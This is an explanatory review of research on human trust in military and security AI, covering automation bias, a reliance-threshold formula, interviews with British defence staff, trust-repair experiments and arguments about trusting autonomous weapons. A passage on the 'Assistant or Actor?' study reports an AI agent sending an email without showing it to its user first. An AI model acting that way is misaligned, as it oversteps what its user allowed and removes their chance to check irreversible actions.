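# Why trust in AI is hard to gain and keep in military and security settings

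## How the cost of failure changes what trust requires

Armed forces, police and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, warn of incoming missiles, steer vehicles and recommend targets. Much of this software is decision support, which ranks or recommends options for a person to accept or reject. Some of it runs autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. These systems are of little use unless people are willing to depend on them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on that willingness to the 1980s, when researchers found that operators had followed plainly wrong computer advice in some accidents and disregarded correct information in others.

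One argument for treating military and security work as a special case starts from the fact that a wrong output can kill many people. A user who knows this needs to be more certain that an output is right before acting on it. That certainty comes from a long record of use in realistic conditions, but few such records exist because wars are rare, the systems are secret and the enemy keeps changing. On this view, trust therefore forms slowly and on little evidence, and a single bad failure can destroy it.

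In *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) draw on ten interviews with people in British defence and security to describe trust as easily lost, hard to regain and "rarely 'fixable'". *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018), an engineering paper from Britain's defence laboratory and two partners, similarly argues that a wrong decision in combat carries "high regret", so any AI that takes part in the decision needs a high degree of trust.

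Each step is plausible, but the weakest is the inference that users need more certainty because failure is harmful. It holds only when doing nothing does little harm.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the ways they come apart

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when its failure would harm them or others. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that dependence. A crew can trust a system more or less than it deserves.

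Most later work starts from Lee and See (2004), who, in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour, because an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for lack of time or because switching it on is not worth the effort. Other researchers include willingness in the definition. A much-cited 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See quote, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Later work has blurred the two definitions, and Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, even credit Lee and See with the willingness version. The difference matters little in practice, and less than the fact that these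 definitions assume the person who trusts is the person at risk, which is often false in defence.

Lee and See's central idea is calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual reliability in the task and conditions at hand. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. In their terms, trust has poor "resolution" if large changes in what a system can do produce only small changes in how much the user trusts it. It has low "specificity" if the user trusts or distrusts the whole system at all times, even though one mode works and another does not, or the system works in open desert but fails in a town. A user's trust can therefore look right on average but be seriously wrong in particular cases.

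Badly calibrated trust leads to what are usually called misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting it), terms that Parasuraman and Riley distinguished in 1997. They also used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating whatever they can and leaving the operator with the rest. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

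One tendency behind these errors is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or relying on its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 and called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Trusted Partners*, a 2021 Georgetown University study of military AI by Konaev, Huang and Chahal, describes a flight-simulator experiment with 25 pilots that tested both forms of this bias. The pilots missed 55% of the automation failures that no alert pointed out. When a false alert announced an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although every other engine reading was normal. Konaev and colleagues count overtrust as a form of inappropriate reliance, and in that wider sense, overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

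Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as or better than the alternative. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes experiments in which a change of procedure was enough to turn automation bias into algorithm aversion. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid judged each slide too. When students saw the aid's verdict before deciding, they erred on 27% of the slides it got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which the researchers interpreted as a tendency towards overreliance. In other experiments, students saw the verdict only after committing to their own answer, and later chose whether their own answers or the aid's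 would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. The stakes were much lower than in combat, but the results are a reason not to treat trust as a fixed trait of a person or a profession.

### The reliance threshold

Dzindolet and colleagues start from the principle that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. A simple calculation based on this principle shows how sure a user needs to be before relying on the aid.

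Suppose a system recommends an action and the user must either act on the advice or ignore it. Let p be the probability that the advice is correct. Let B be the gain from acting on correct advice, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and D the loss from ignoring correct advice. Acting brings B with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)L. Ignoring the advice costs D if the advice was correct and nothing if it was wrong, so its expected value is −pD. Acting is the better choice when

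pB − (1 − p)L > −pD,

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B + D).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. Here it is for five cases, with B set at 1 throughout:

| Loss from acting on wrong advice (L) | Loss from ignoring correct advice (D) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 999 | 999 | about 0.5 |
| 999 | 9,000 | about 0.1 |

The top three rows show the familiar argument that the more harm a mistake would do, the more confidence the user needs before acting. Suppose software marks a lorry as an enemy supply vehicle, the lorry will stay where it is, and waiting does no harm. If a mistaken strike would do no more harm than a correct one would do good, 50% confidence is enough. If it would do 999 times as much harm, because the lorry may be full of refugees, the user should hold off until the chance of error is below one in a thousand.

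In the bottom two rows, a mistake does just as much harm, but the user should act on far weaker evidence. Suppose the software reports a missile heading for a ship with several hundred people aboard. Firing at an airliner by mistake would be a catastrophe, but so would failing to fire at a real missile. When the two losses are equal, the probability needed to justify firing drops to about one half. When ignoring a true warning is about nine times as bad as acting on a false one, the user should act even though the warning is probably false.

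So high stakes as such do not raise the bar. Multiply L, B and D all by a thousand and the threshold stays exactly where it was. What raises it is an imbalance between the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of wrongly holding back, and that imbalance can run in either direction within a single watch on a single ship. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine look a little less foolish in this light. A real fire left burning may cost far more than an engine lost by mistake, at least on an aircraft with another engine. (They also had normal readings in front of them, which should have lowered p a good deal.)

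Calibrated trust does not settle whether to rely on a system. A user who knows that a system is right 95 times in 100 is perfectly calibrated, but should still follow its advice on some tasks and refuse it on others. Here, p is the chance that a particular piece of advice is correct, which can differ from the system's advertised accuracy. Where real threats are rare, for example, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

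People can usually check before they act, an option the two-way choice leaves out. If a check always reveals the truth and making it means a loss of c, checking is better than acting at once whenever c is smaller than (1 − p)L, the expected loss from error. With L at 999 and an even chance of error, almost any check is worth making. Urgency changes this because it increases c. If the missile arrives while the officer is still looking for a second source, c also includes D.

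Dzindolet and colleagues argued that heavy penalties for failure make people work harder at a task and therefore rely less on machines. They predicted that in combat, disuse of automation may be the larger problem and "misuse may not exist at all". They cited Gulf War soldiers who had told interviewers that they turned their automated systems off. But their framework also lists fatigue and a large number of simultaneous tasks among the factors that increase reliance, and both are common in combat. One experiment they cite found overreliance only among participants who had two other tasks to perform by hand. In contrast, Konaev and colleagues concluded from later research that people under high stress, in emergencies or juggling tasks tend to overtrust machines, even when other indications suggest that the machine is wrong. In 2003, about two years after the prediction, US Patriot missile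 crews shot down two friendly aircraft, and investigators partly blamed uncritical trust in automation.

Reliance that ends in harm is not always overtrust, though. If a warning is 30% likely to be true and ignoring a true warning would mean losing the ship, an officer who fires may have judged correctly and still have killed the wrong people. An officer who never questioned the screen could have caused the same deaths, so the outcome alone does not show which of them overtrusted the system.

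The threshold is a standard for judging reliance, but it poorly describes how people come to rely on a machine. Lee and See make the same point about gain-and-loss accounts of trust in general. Such accounts help establish how much trust would be appropriate, but experts seldom calculate this way, and feeling strongly influences their trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) lists three ways operators can go wrong. They may not notice that they have a choice between the machine and their own judgement, they may misjudge the value of each, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. Better information addresses the misjudgement but may not prevent the other two errors. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a 1994 study in which details about an expert system improved people's sense of its reliability but hardly changed their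 willingness to take its advice.

### Why scarce evidence makes trust fragile

A threshold of 0.999 is useful only to someone who can tell whether p, the probability that the system is right, is above it. A handful of exercises cannot distinguish a system that is right 99 times in 100 from one that is right 999 times in 1,000. Doing so takes a very large number of trials, so users have to base their confidence on something else.

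Lee and See identify three possible sources of trust in a machine: performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works and whether its method suits the situation), and purpose (what its designers built it for). They report that trust resting on several of these tends to be stable, while trust resting on only one tends to be fragile. They also observe that people often learn these things about a machine in the reverse of the order in which they learn them about another person. A new user has no history with the machine, but a manual or briefing explains its purpose, so trust begins there, close to an act of faith, and the user learns the rest from experience.

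In peacetime a military user may stay at that early stage for years. There is no record of how the system performs in war, and its process may be secret or too complex for anyone on the crew to follow, so the user has to rely on the word of the manufacturer and the chain of command. Lee and See warn that trust based on roles, rules and categories works well in normal operation but can collapse when conditions stop being normal, and combat seldom matches what the crew was briefed to expect.

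People who expect more of a system lose more trust when it fails. Students in the Fort Sill experiments were told that the aid was imperfect, but before using it they still guessed that it would make about 14 errors in 200 slides, compared with about 46 for a human helper. Konaev and colleagues write that when an error shows people that a system is less capable than they expected, they tend to overcorrect and rate it below its real reliability. Early errors reduce trust the most. This partly explains how the same users can trust a system too much in the first month and too little in the second.

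### What sets military and security use apart

Much of the evidence on trust in automation comes from aviation and health care, which are also dangerous fields. How far that evidence applies to military and security settings depends on which of the following conditions those fields share.

- An adversary tries to deceive the system. Pearson and colleagues note that the enemy may even use AI of its own to manage the deception. Konaev and colleagues cite an image of a turtle that an algorithm took for a gun after changes to the pixels that no human eye could see. Doctors and airline pilots rarely face anything like this. Tumours and thunderstorms do not study the software that looks for them.
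- Time is short. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard point out that a user may have to deploy a system without pausing to wonder whether to trust it. Emergency doctors and pilots with a cockpit warning know the same pressure, so this condition is shared.
- Secrecy keeps evidence from the people who need it. A unit may never hear that the same system failed elsewhere. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard called their access to a defence organisation "an unusual privilege" and gave it a pseudonym. Medicine has patient confidentiality and trade secrets, but medical researchers publish trials, and investigators of airline accidents publish their findings.
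- Real trials are few. Armed forces often operate in new settings for which, as Pearson and colleagues put it, there is "very little training data". The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives scarce data and the deception of models a heading each. Hospitals and airlines use their systems every day and build up a record quickly, although for rare emergencies they too depend on simulators.
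- The harm from a mistake often falls on people other than the user. This is just as true in medicine, where the patient bears the doctor's error. It is only partly true in aviation, since the pilot is on board.

Adversaries do more than anything else to make test results unreliable. A hospital that measures a scanner's accuracy on last year's patients can expect something similar next year, but an army that tests a target recogniser on last year's vehicles cannot, because the enemy has every reason to find the cases in which it fails and produce more of them. Good test results still have some value, but they were obtained when nobody was yet trying to defeat the system.

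The threshold also depends on how heavily the user weighs harm to others. In the formula, L is the whole loss from a wrong action, whoever suffers it, but a user may not weigh a stranger's death as heavily as a comrade's. In the row of the table where L and D are both 999, the threshold is about one half. If the user counts only a tenth of the harm to strangers but all of the danger to their own side, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and a warning with a 90% chance of being false is enough reason to fire. Military law, training and conscience all push the threshold back up, but no formula gives the size of their effect.

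## What British defence staff say about gaining and losing trust

People who use military systems seldom put a number on their trust, but some have described how they gain and lose it. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, of the University of Southampton, interviewed ten people online over a year, for about an hour each. A research director at a defence and security organisation helped them find participants. The ten included an army major with a background in special operations, a helicopter pilot who also instructs, a designer of underwater vehicles, a safety regulator with 23 years in the Air Force and the head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing. Several of the others study how people work with machines. The researchers asked about "autonomous systems", a loose term that here covered drones, crewless underwater craft and software that shows users what is around them.

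### Three kinds of trust

Most participants defined trust as reliability or confidence, but they disagreed about how much control to give up. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard sorted the answers into three kinds of trust, using both the transcripts and earlier sociological theory.

Absolute trust is unquestioned, so the user hands over the task and stops watching. It came mostly from participants in less senior positions, usually in land forces, where training teaches soldiers to act on orders. "I trust something because I'm told to," one participant said of the chain of command. This trust does not depend on any record of the machine's performance that the user has seen. It can be well calibrated only if someone more senior has checked the system and knows the conditions in which the soldier will use it.

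Interactional trust is conditional, and rises or falls with use. The study compares it to keeping a hand on the gearstick, and found it mainly among technical, security and intelligence staff, who preferred to keep evaluating a system and never fully decide whether to trust it. One participant who works with underwater vehicles said that trust grows when a vehicle repeats exactly what it did before in the same surroundings, and that "even the slight variations in its behaviour" reduce it. The safety regulator thought users should stop expecting identical behaviour, and instead trust a system to reach the right outcome and find out why whenever it doesn't. That would be difficult for users, because if they can't predict what a system will do, they lose the easiest way of noticing that something is wrong.

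Self-based trust rests on the user's own ability to understand the system, override it and manage without it. The paper links it to pilots, who have to cope in the air if the system fails. The helicopter pilot wanted to know how a system communicates failure and whether its performance declines gradually. An analyst raised a less technical objection, that many aircrew joined up to fly the aircraft and drop the bombs themselves. Better reliability would not meet that objection, though fighter pilots came to accept at least one safety system that briefly takes the controls from them.

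The same person could hold more than one of these attitudes. The participant with the underwater vehicles admitted to treating them like sheepdogs and expecting them to have an intuition that a software engineer ought to know they lack. A human factors engineer, whose job is to fit equipment to the people who use it, said that when you are tired and overloaded, "It's just quite nice to go with it". That remark deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Most of the other participants described trust as something a system has to earn, but this engineer described relying on a system because of exhaustion, without it having earned that trust. This fits the older evidence that fatigue and competing tasks increase reliance.

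### What the interviewees say breaks trust

One of the analysts asked the interviewer to imagine a system that reports "a load of bad guys in that bus". Someone drops a weapon on it, and it turns out to be a school bus. She said trust would then be very hard to rebuild because the consequences are so huge. Her example was hypothetical, although a strike during the war on Iran did hit a school in Minab in 2026. It combines an error with a terrible result. She may well be right that users would forgive the same error more easily if the bus were empty, but an interview can't settle that.

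Participants also described smaller things that reduce trust. The helicopter pilot loses trust when something unexpected happens and he cannot work out why, because he then can't tell whether it will happen again. The analyst had noticed that bad experiences with other technology make people less trusting, and that satnavs are a common example.

The army major compared machines with colleagues. If a fellow commander repeatedly fails to turn up at a rendezvous, the major stops trusting him and makes contingency plans. If an autonomous vehicle fails, "it's easier to discard tech as an option". He thought human failures were easier to understand and predict. But he loses trust in the commander too, and the army can't set a commander aside as easily as a vehicle. Some of what looks like harsher judgement of machines may reflect how easy they are to stop using.

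Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that striving for absolute trust is "not only unworkable but unviable". They argue that people in this sector are highly trained and both want and need to use their own judgement, so developers should design for interactional and self-based trust. They advise developers to involve users in the design, test in varied conditions, and build systems that give feedback in real time and explain their decisions in terms the user understands. Training should cover what a system cannot do as well as how to operate it. One participant, a specialist in gun systems, conceded that his colleagues had added automation to help users but had not trained them sufficiently.

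Most of this is sensible, but the rejection of absolute trust is a judgement about what armed forces should want, since the authors also report that some people do trust absolutely because they were ordered to. The advice on explanation is also difficult to apply. The regulator himself said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs, so his side was working on visual indicators. A green light is easier to read than a number, but it probably won't show whether a system clears a threshold as high as 0.999.

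Ten people are too few to show how common any of these attitudes is, and all ten were recruited through one organisation. Several of them work on making systems more trustworthy, so they have probably thought about the subject more than most users have. They described their own attitudes and nobody observed them at work, so an officer who speaks of constant checking may check less on a night shift. The interviews included no surgeons or airline pilots, so they cannot show that defence staff differ from other people whose mistakes can kill.

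The link between roles and kinds of trust is weaker still. The remark about trusting something "because I'm told to" came from the Air Force veteran, and no participant is listed as a junior soldier. The army major is quoted for both absolute and self-based trust, though the authors acknowledge that people sometimes shifted between kinds. One participant is listed as a female analyst but described in the text as a man who works with underwater vehicles, which matches a different entry. This may be a labelling error, but with ten participants, one error can change the picture of a whole group. The three kinds are useful descriptions of how a person might trust a machine, but the account of which people trust in which way is closer to a hypothesis.

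### Do people lose trust faster than they gain it?

The belief that trust is slow to build and quickly lost is common well beyond these interviews. Krause (2021) repeats it in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a policy review from King's College London, and adds that failures which cause injury or compromise the mission do particular damage, but offers no data. Krause also notes that there is little evidence on what members of the armed forces think. The exception was a survey in which Australian officer cadets rated 13 considerations about using autonomous systems. Worries about safety and accurate targeting lowered their trust, while cost savings, which officials often use as an argument for these systems, hardly mattered to them. Evidence on how trust changes after an error has to come from experiments with civilians doing harmless tasks.

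In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles, in which flat shapes fit together into a picture, alongside a one-armed robot. The robot did the first puzzle properly. In the second, fourth and sixth, the researchers made it freeze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong slot, or miss a piece and carry on as if holding it. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust averaged 6.66 after the first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. The next two failures changed trust only slightly.

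One failure lowered the robot's rating by about a point, a real but modest drop. People had given it nearly full marks after a single puzzle, so trust also came quickly in this experiment. Tabatabaei and colleagues collected ratings only after the first puzzle and after each failure, so their data don't show how far trust recovered during the successful puzzles in between. Their abstract suggests that a mixture of failures hurts trust more than repeating the same one, but the difference was statistically significant only for how intelligent the robot seemed, and only after the second failure.

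Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. In their experiment, 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. A tool that works nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents per diagram, and one that works half the time is worth up to 25. So between one error and five, the tool's value fell by 20 cents but the average bid fell by only 6. If anything, participants reacted too little to additional errors, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. However, participants had to write their own prompts, and may have doubted those as much as the tool. Every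 participant also saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, come closer to measuring the two speeds separately. They asked 200 people to judge, 50 times over, whether an AI had correctly named the commonest colour in a cloud of moving dots. Participants had only the AI's stated confidence to go on, and learned the answer after each judgement. Li and Steyvers then fitted a model to the judgements. In the model a person holds an estimate v, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the AI is right this time. The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person's baseline trust b then moves by some fraction α of the surprise:

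new b = old b + α(g − v).

People did not always lose trust faster than they gained it. When the AI overstated its confidence, the fraction α was larger after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). When the AI understated its confidence, α was larger after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). People seem to have learned most from whichever outcomes exposed the AI's bias.

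The formula also shows why trust can seem to collapse after a single failure even if α is the same for gains and losses. If a user expects a system to be right 95 times in 100, a correct output brings a surprise of 0.05 and an error a surprise of 0.95, so the error moves trust 19 times as far. Over 100 outputs with five errors, though, the 95 small gains and five large losses cancel out. Calibrated trust in a reliable system should therefore drop steeply and recover slowly, and this pattern doesn't prove that users are being unfair to the system. Users with absolute trust can lose the most trust, unless their trust never depended on the system's record.

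*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) illustrates the same arithmetic with a simulation. Each failure counted 1.5 times as much as a success, yet total losses of trust were only 13% of total gains when the robot was 90% reliable. But gains also exceeded losses when the robot failed 70% of the time, which is a reason to doubt that the simulation's settings resemble real people.

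Users may also stop relying on a system even though their opinion of it has hardly changed. Suppose an officer needs to be 99.9% sure before acting on a target recommendation, and believes the system is right 99.95% of the time. After one bad strike, the officer's estimate falls to 99.8%. The officer still thinks the system is excellent, but should no longer act on its recommendation alone. Getting back above 99.9% is slow for reasons that have little to do with psychology. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the unit would need about 3,000 uses in a row without an error. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) point out that armed forces meet their adversaries only sporadically. Many systems would therefore not reach 3,000 error-free uses before the war ended.

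None of this tests the analyst's claim about the school bus, that the harm itself makes a failure hard to forgive. Tabatabaei and colleagues found that participants ranked the misplaced triangle and the missed piece as worse than the freeze, and that trust was lower after the worse failures. But ethics rules required every failure to be harmless, so even the most severe ones only spoiled a puzzle.

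In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave tasks to an AI agent, a program that acts on a computer for its user. Their trust fell most when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. After a higher-stakes task, in which the agent only identified a file that they could check themselves, their trust was about the same as after the low-stakes tasks. The paper attributes the difference to irreversibility. This may be the cause, and if so it would matter a great deal for weapons, but the email also reached another person and was sent without permission, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

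In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot, and compared the results with earlier data from 157 people who had received academic advice, a lower-stakes setting. An expert's mistake lowered people's opinion of the expert in both settings, and the size of the drop did not differ systematically between them. This is evidence against the idea that higher stakes make people less forgiving, but it is weak because the mistakes were a human's, the technician corrected every one during the scan, and medicine differs from academic advice in much more than its stakes.

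### Apology, explanation and better performance

Some trust returns when a machine acknowledges its failure. In the tangram experiment, the robot sometimes ignored its failure, sometimes said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it, and sometimes named the fault, apologised and corrected it. After a misplaced or missed piece, trust was higher when the robot acknowledged the problem than when it said nothing, and the vague acknowledgement raised trust about as much as the full one. After a freeze, acknowledging the problem made no reliable difference, and many participants had taken the pause for ordinary processing.

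In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot broke people's trust and gave some of them an explanation as it did so, which helped their trust recover over time. The paper also describes earlier work by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to bring trust back to its starting level, although the robot in that work kept failing, which may have left no time for repair. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports that people generally prefer a chatbot's apology to explain the error, but the study did not include a chatbot that made no apology, so it shows more about which apologies people prefer than about whether apologies repair trust.

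A review of earlier studies in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) concludes that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler attempt to repair trust would have. A manufacturer that tells a regiment the latest update has fixed the fault is making such a promise.

A machine's performance seems to affect trust more than anything it says about that performance. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust in a robot at five points during construction-style tasks: at the start and after a success, a scripted failure, an apology and a pause for reflection. Success raised trust quickly and failure cut it sharply. An expressive apology recovered some of the loss but did not replace good performance.

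These findings give some support to the Southampton advice on feedback and explanation, but they also show a risk in following it. People trusted the robot that vaguely admitted a fault more than the silent one, even though it was no more reliable. That is harmless in a puzzle, but in a targeting cell, a system that explains itself well after an error could regain trust it should not have until someone has found and removed the cause.

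### Trust in the people around the machine

When a military system fails, the explanation usually comes from a person, such as a commander, an instructor or the manufacturer's engineer. In *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne of the Alan Turing Institute in London suggest that trust belongs with those people rather than with the system. They distinguish trust between people, who can betray one another, from reliance on an object, which can only disappoint. A parachutist relies on the parachute but trusts the people who made, packed and maintained it. Both count as trust if the word means willingness to depend on something, but the distinction is still useful because a questionnaire about a system's dependability can miss much of what its user depends on.

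Barrett-Taylor and Byrne also object to organisations that treat a lack of trust as an obstacle to remove, because a sceptical user may have good reasons. Part of the Southampton advice is open to this objection. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard recommend visual displays and closer engagement with users partly because these raise confidence, but they could do so without improving the system. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne present no results of their own, though. They propose mapping the people, components and beliefs around a particular system, then asking its users which parts they trust.

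Balis and O'Neill reach a similar view in their work on command. They list five "trust points": the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the data it takes in, the way it processes them, its outputs, and the organisation around it. They write that trust multiplies across these points, so zero trust at one makes overall trust zero. They don't measure trust at any of the five, so the multiplication is best read as a metaphor. Taken literally, it would mean that mild doubts at every point produce serious distrust, since a score of 0.8 at each would give about 0.33 overall.

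Balis and O'Neill consider the organisation the hardest of the five. In a traditional headquarters, each layer checks and authorises information before passing it on, so a fast system will be wasted even if every officer believes its outputs. They therefore expect headquarters to become smaller and flatter. This is arguably more about getting value from AI than about trusting it. Their paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, which sells technology to armed forces, and they largely assume that AI will and should spread through military decision-making.

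Their best example, which doesn't involve AI, came from a retired French colonel. He told them that the parachute regiments lost confidence when the French Army brought in machines to pack parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed, and this helped to restore confidence. One safe jump is very little evidence that the machine is reliable, but the paratroopers know that a supervisor who has to jump has a strong reason to keep it in good order. The trust they regained was largely in a person, much as Barrett-Taylor and Byrne would predict.

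Balis and O'Neill call this "transitive" trust, because it passes from a person to the machine. They expect it to weaken as AI systems spread beyond the small circle of users who know the developers. Trust can also pass through the chain of command, as when a soldier trusts a system because of an order, but nobody along the chain may have checked the system. Balis and O'Neill observe that people who receive an expert opinion, from a machine or a human, are more inclined to accept it than to doubt it. A commander who vouches for a system on the manufacturer's word therefore gives subordinates confidence based on very little evidence.

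It is less clear who loses trust when a system that a commander has vouched for goes wrong. Kim and colleagues found that when an AI assistant caught an expert's mistake, participants trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI hardly changed. The study did not include the case that matters most for a commander, in which the AI makes the mistake and a human has vouched for it. The French remedy would be hard to copy for a targeting system. It worked because the supervisor shared the paratroopers' risk, and an officer who vouches for a targeting system runs no comparable risk.

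## Can soldiers trust an autonomous weapon as equipment or as a comrade?

Soldiers trust a rifle because they know what it will do, and they trust one another because they understand why the other person acts. They have neither kind of knowledge about a weapon that picks its own targets. A paratrooper who trusts the person who packed the parachute has little else to worry about, but an autonomous weapon can do something that nobody who vouched for it expected. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argued that armed forces currently give soldiers no way to develop the trust that such a weapon requires.

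### The argument

Roff and Danks are concerned with a narrow class of weapons. Their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, describe an autonomous weapon that also responds to changes in context and plans beyond its immediate goal. They thought such weapons would probably arrive in the near future. Their argument would not cover a gun that selects its own targets by a fixed rule, such as firing at anything that approaches a ship too fast.

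The argument runs as follows:

1. Soldiers need only "thin" trust in their equipment, which means knowing what it will do in familiar conditions. The reasons for a rifle's behaviour are purely mechanical.
2. Soldiers need "thick" trust in one another. Battlefields change quickly and training cannot cover everything, so they must be able to rely on comrades in situations that none of them has met before. Knowing why a comrade acts makes this possible.
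3. Thin trust in an autonomous weapon is hard to achieve, because the weapon may behave in new ways even in familiar conditions.
4. Thick trust is hard to achieve too, because the weapon has no human beliefs or desires, and soldiers are unlikely to know what drives its behaviour instead.
5. So soldiers will struggle to trust the weapon, and more autonomy can mean less trust.

Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, an essay mostly about self-driving cars, explains why autonomy conflicts with predictability. A machine that never surprised anyone would be merely automatic, and people often want an autonomous system because it can find a good course of action that they would have missed. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in one game partly through a move that no human player would have made.

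Danks also explains why watching a machine does not reveal its reasons. People can work out one another's reasons because they think in roughly similar ways. When a ball rolls into the road, most drivers slow down in case a child runs after it. A self-driving car might treat the ball as an obstacle and swerve without slowing. Passengers who had watched it drive well for months and assumed it was concerned for children would have been wrong about its reasons.

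The argument is about whether soldiers have good grounds for trust, but they may be willing to depend on the weapon anyway because someone ordered them to. In an interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks described autonomous weapons as ones whose functioning is not entirely predictable "given the knowledge of the person deploying the system". That makes the link between autonomy and unpredictability nearly true by definition, but it also suggests a solution, since a person who knew more might find the same weapon predictable.

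Some evidence suggests that soldiers share the worry. *Trust but Verify*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, describes a survey in which service members trusted AI more when it was non-lethal, worked under human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. Their preference for supervision fits Roff and Danks's conclusion, but the preference for precision fits less well, because knowing that a machine is precise doesn't explain why it acts as it does. Thin trust may matter more to soldiers than Roff and Danks's argument implies.

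### A rifle, a comrade and a drone in a flooded street

Suppose a patrol has trained in dry, open villages and now has to move down a flooded street at dusk. People are wading towards the patrol, holding long objects above their heads. Most are probably residents keeping their belongings dry, but some may be armed.

A soldier whose rifle has been under muddy water can't be sure that it will fire, so she no longer has even thin trust in it. But a rifle can't decide that a man with a broom is a threat. It can go wrong in only a few ways, and she can strip it and check for them.

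Nobody trained the soldier for this street either, and the other soldiers can't predict whether she will shout, take cover or wave people to one side. But they know that she won't shoot until she has seen a weapon, that she would take risks to avoid killing a civilian, and that she understands why people in a flood carry things high. They can rely on her to try to tell residents from fighters. They also have some idea of when she might fail, for instance if she hasn't slept for two days.

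A patrol's drone flies ahead down a street with permission to attack armed people who threaten the soldiers. It made no mistakes in a thousand practice runs. It may have learned to recognise weapons, or it may have learned that people who carry long objects towards soldiers are hostile, a rule that happened to give the right answer in every practice village. Either would explain its record, but if it learned the second rule, it would kill residents of this street whom it would otherwise spare. The drone might also do something else, such as plan a new route and leave the patrol uncovered.

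The rifle is safe in an unfamiliar place mostly because of the person holding it. Roff and Danks's argument is therefore strongest when the machine takes over that person's judgement. If the drone only filmed the street and sent back pictures, the patrol would not need to trust it nearly as much.

### The handler

Roff and Danks left open the possibility that soldiers could trust such weapons, and proposed three changes that might all be necessary. A specialist soldier would act as the weapon's handler, as others do for military dogs. The whole unit would also train with the weapon, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces would change how they develop and buy these systems so that everyone understood them and their uses. A British training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, summarises their paper for defence project teams, but it omits the handler and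 lists the remedies as operator training, transparent design and continuous assessment, which are easier to write into a policy.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) develops the handler idea in much more detail. It borrows Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. A targeting system that hit enemy vehicles every time but never took account of the civilians next to them would earn only performance trust. Safeguards that made a system more ethical might also make it look less reliable, because it would hold its fire more often. Wood thinks people could reasonably, though somewhat awkwardly, call an opaque machine ethical if it always chose restraint when a target was unclear. Sincerity is harder to attribute, because it isn't clear how a machine could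 have it.

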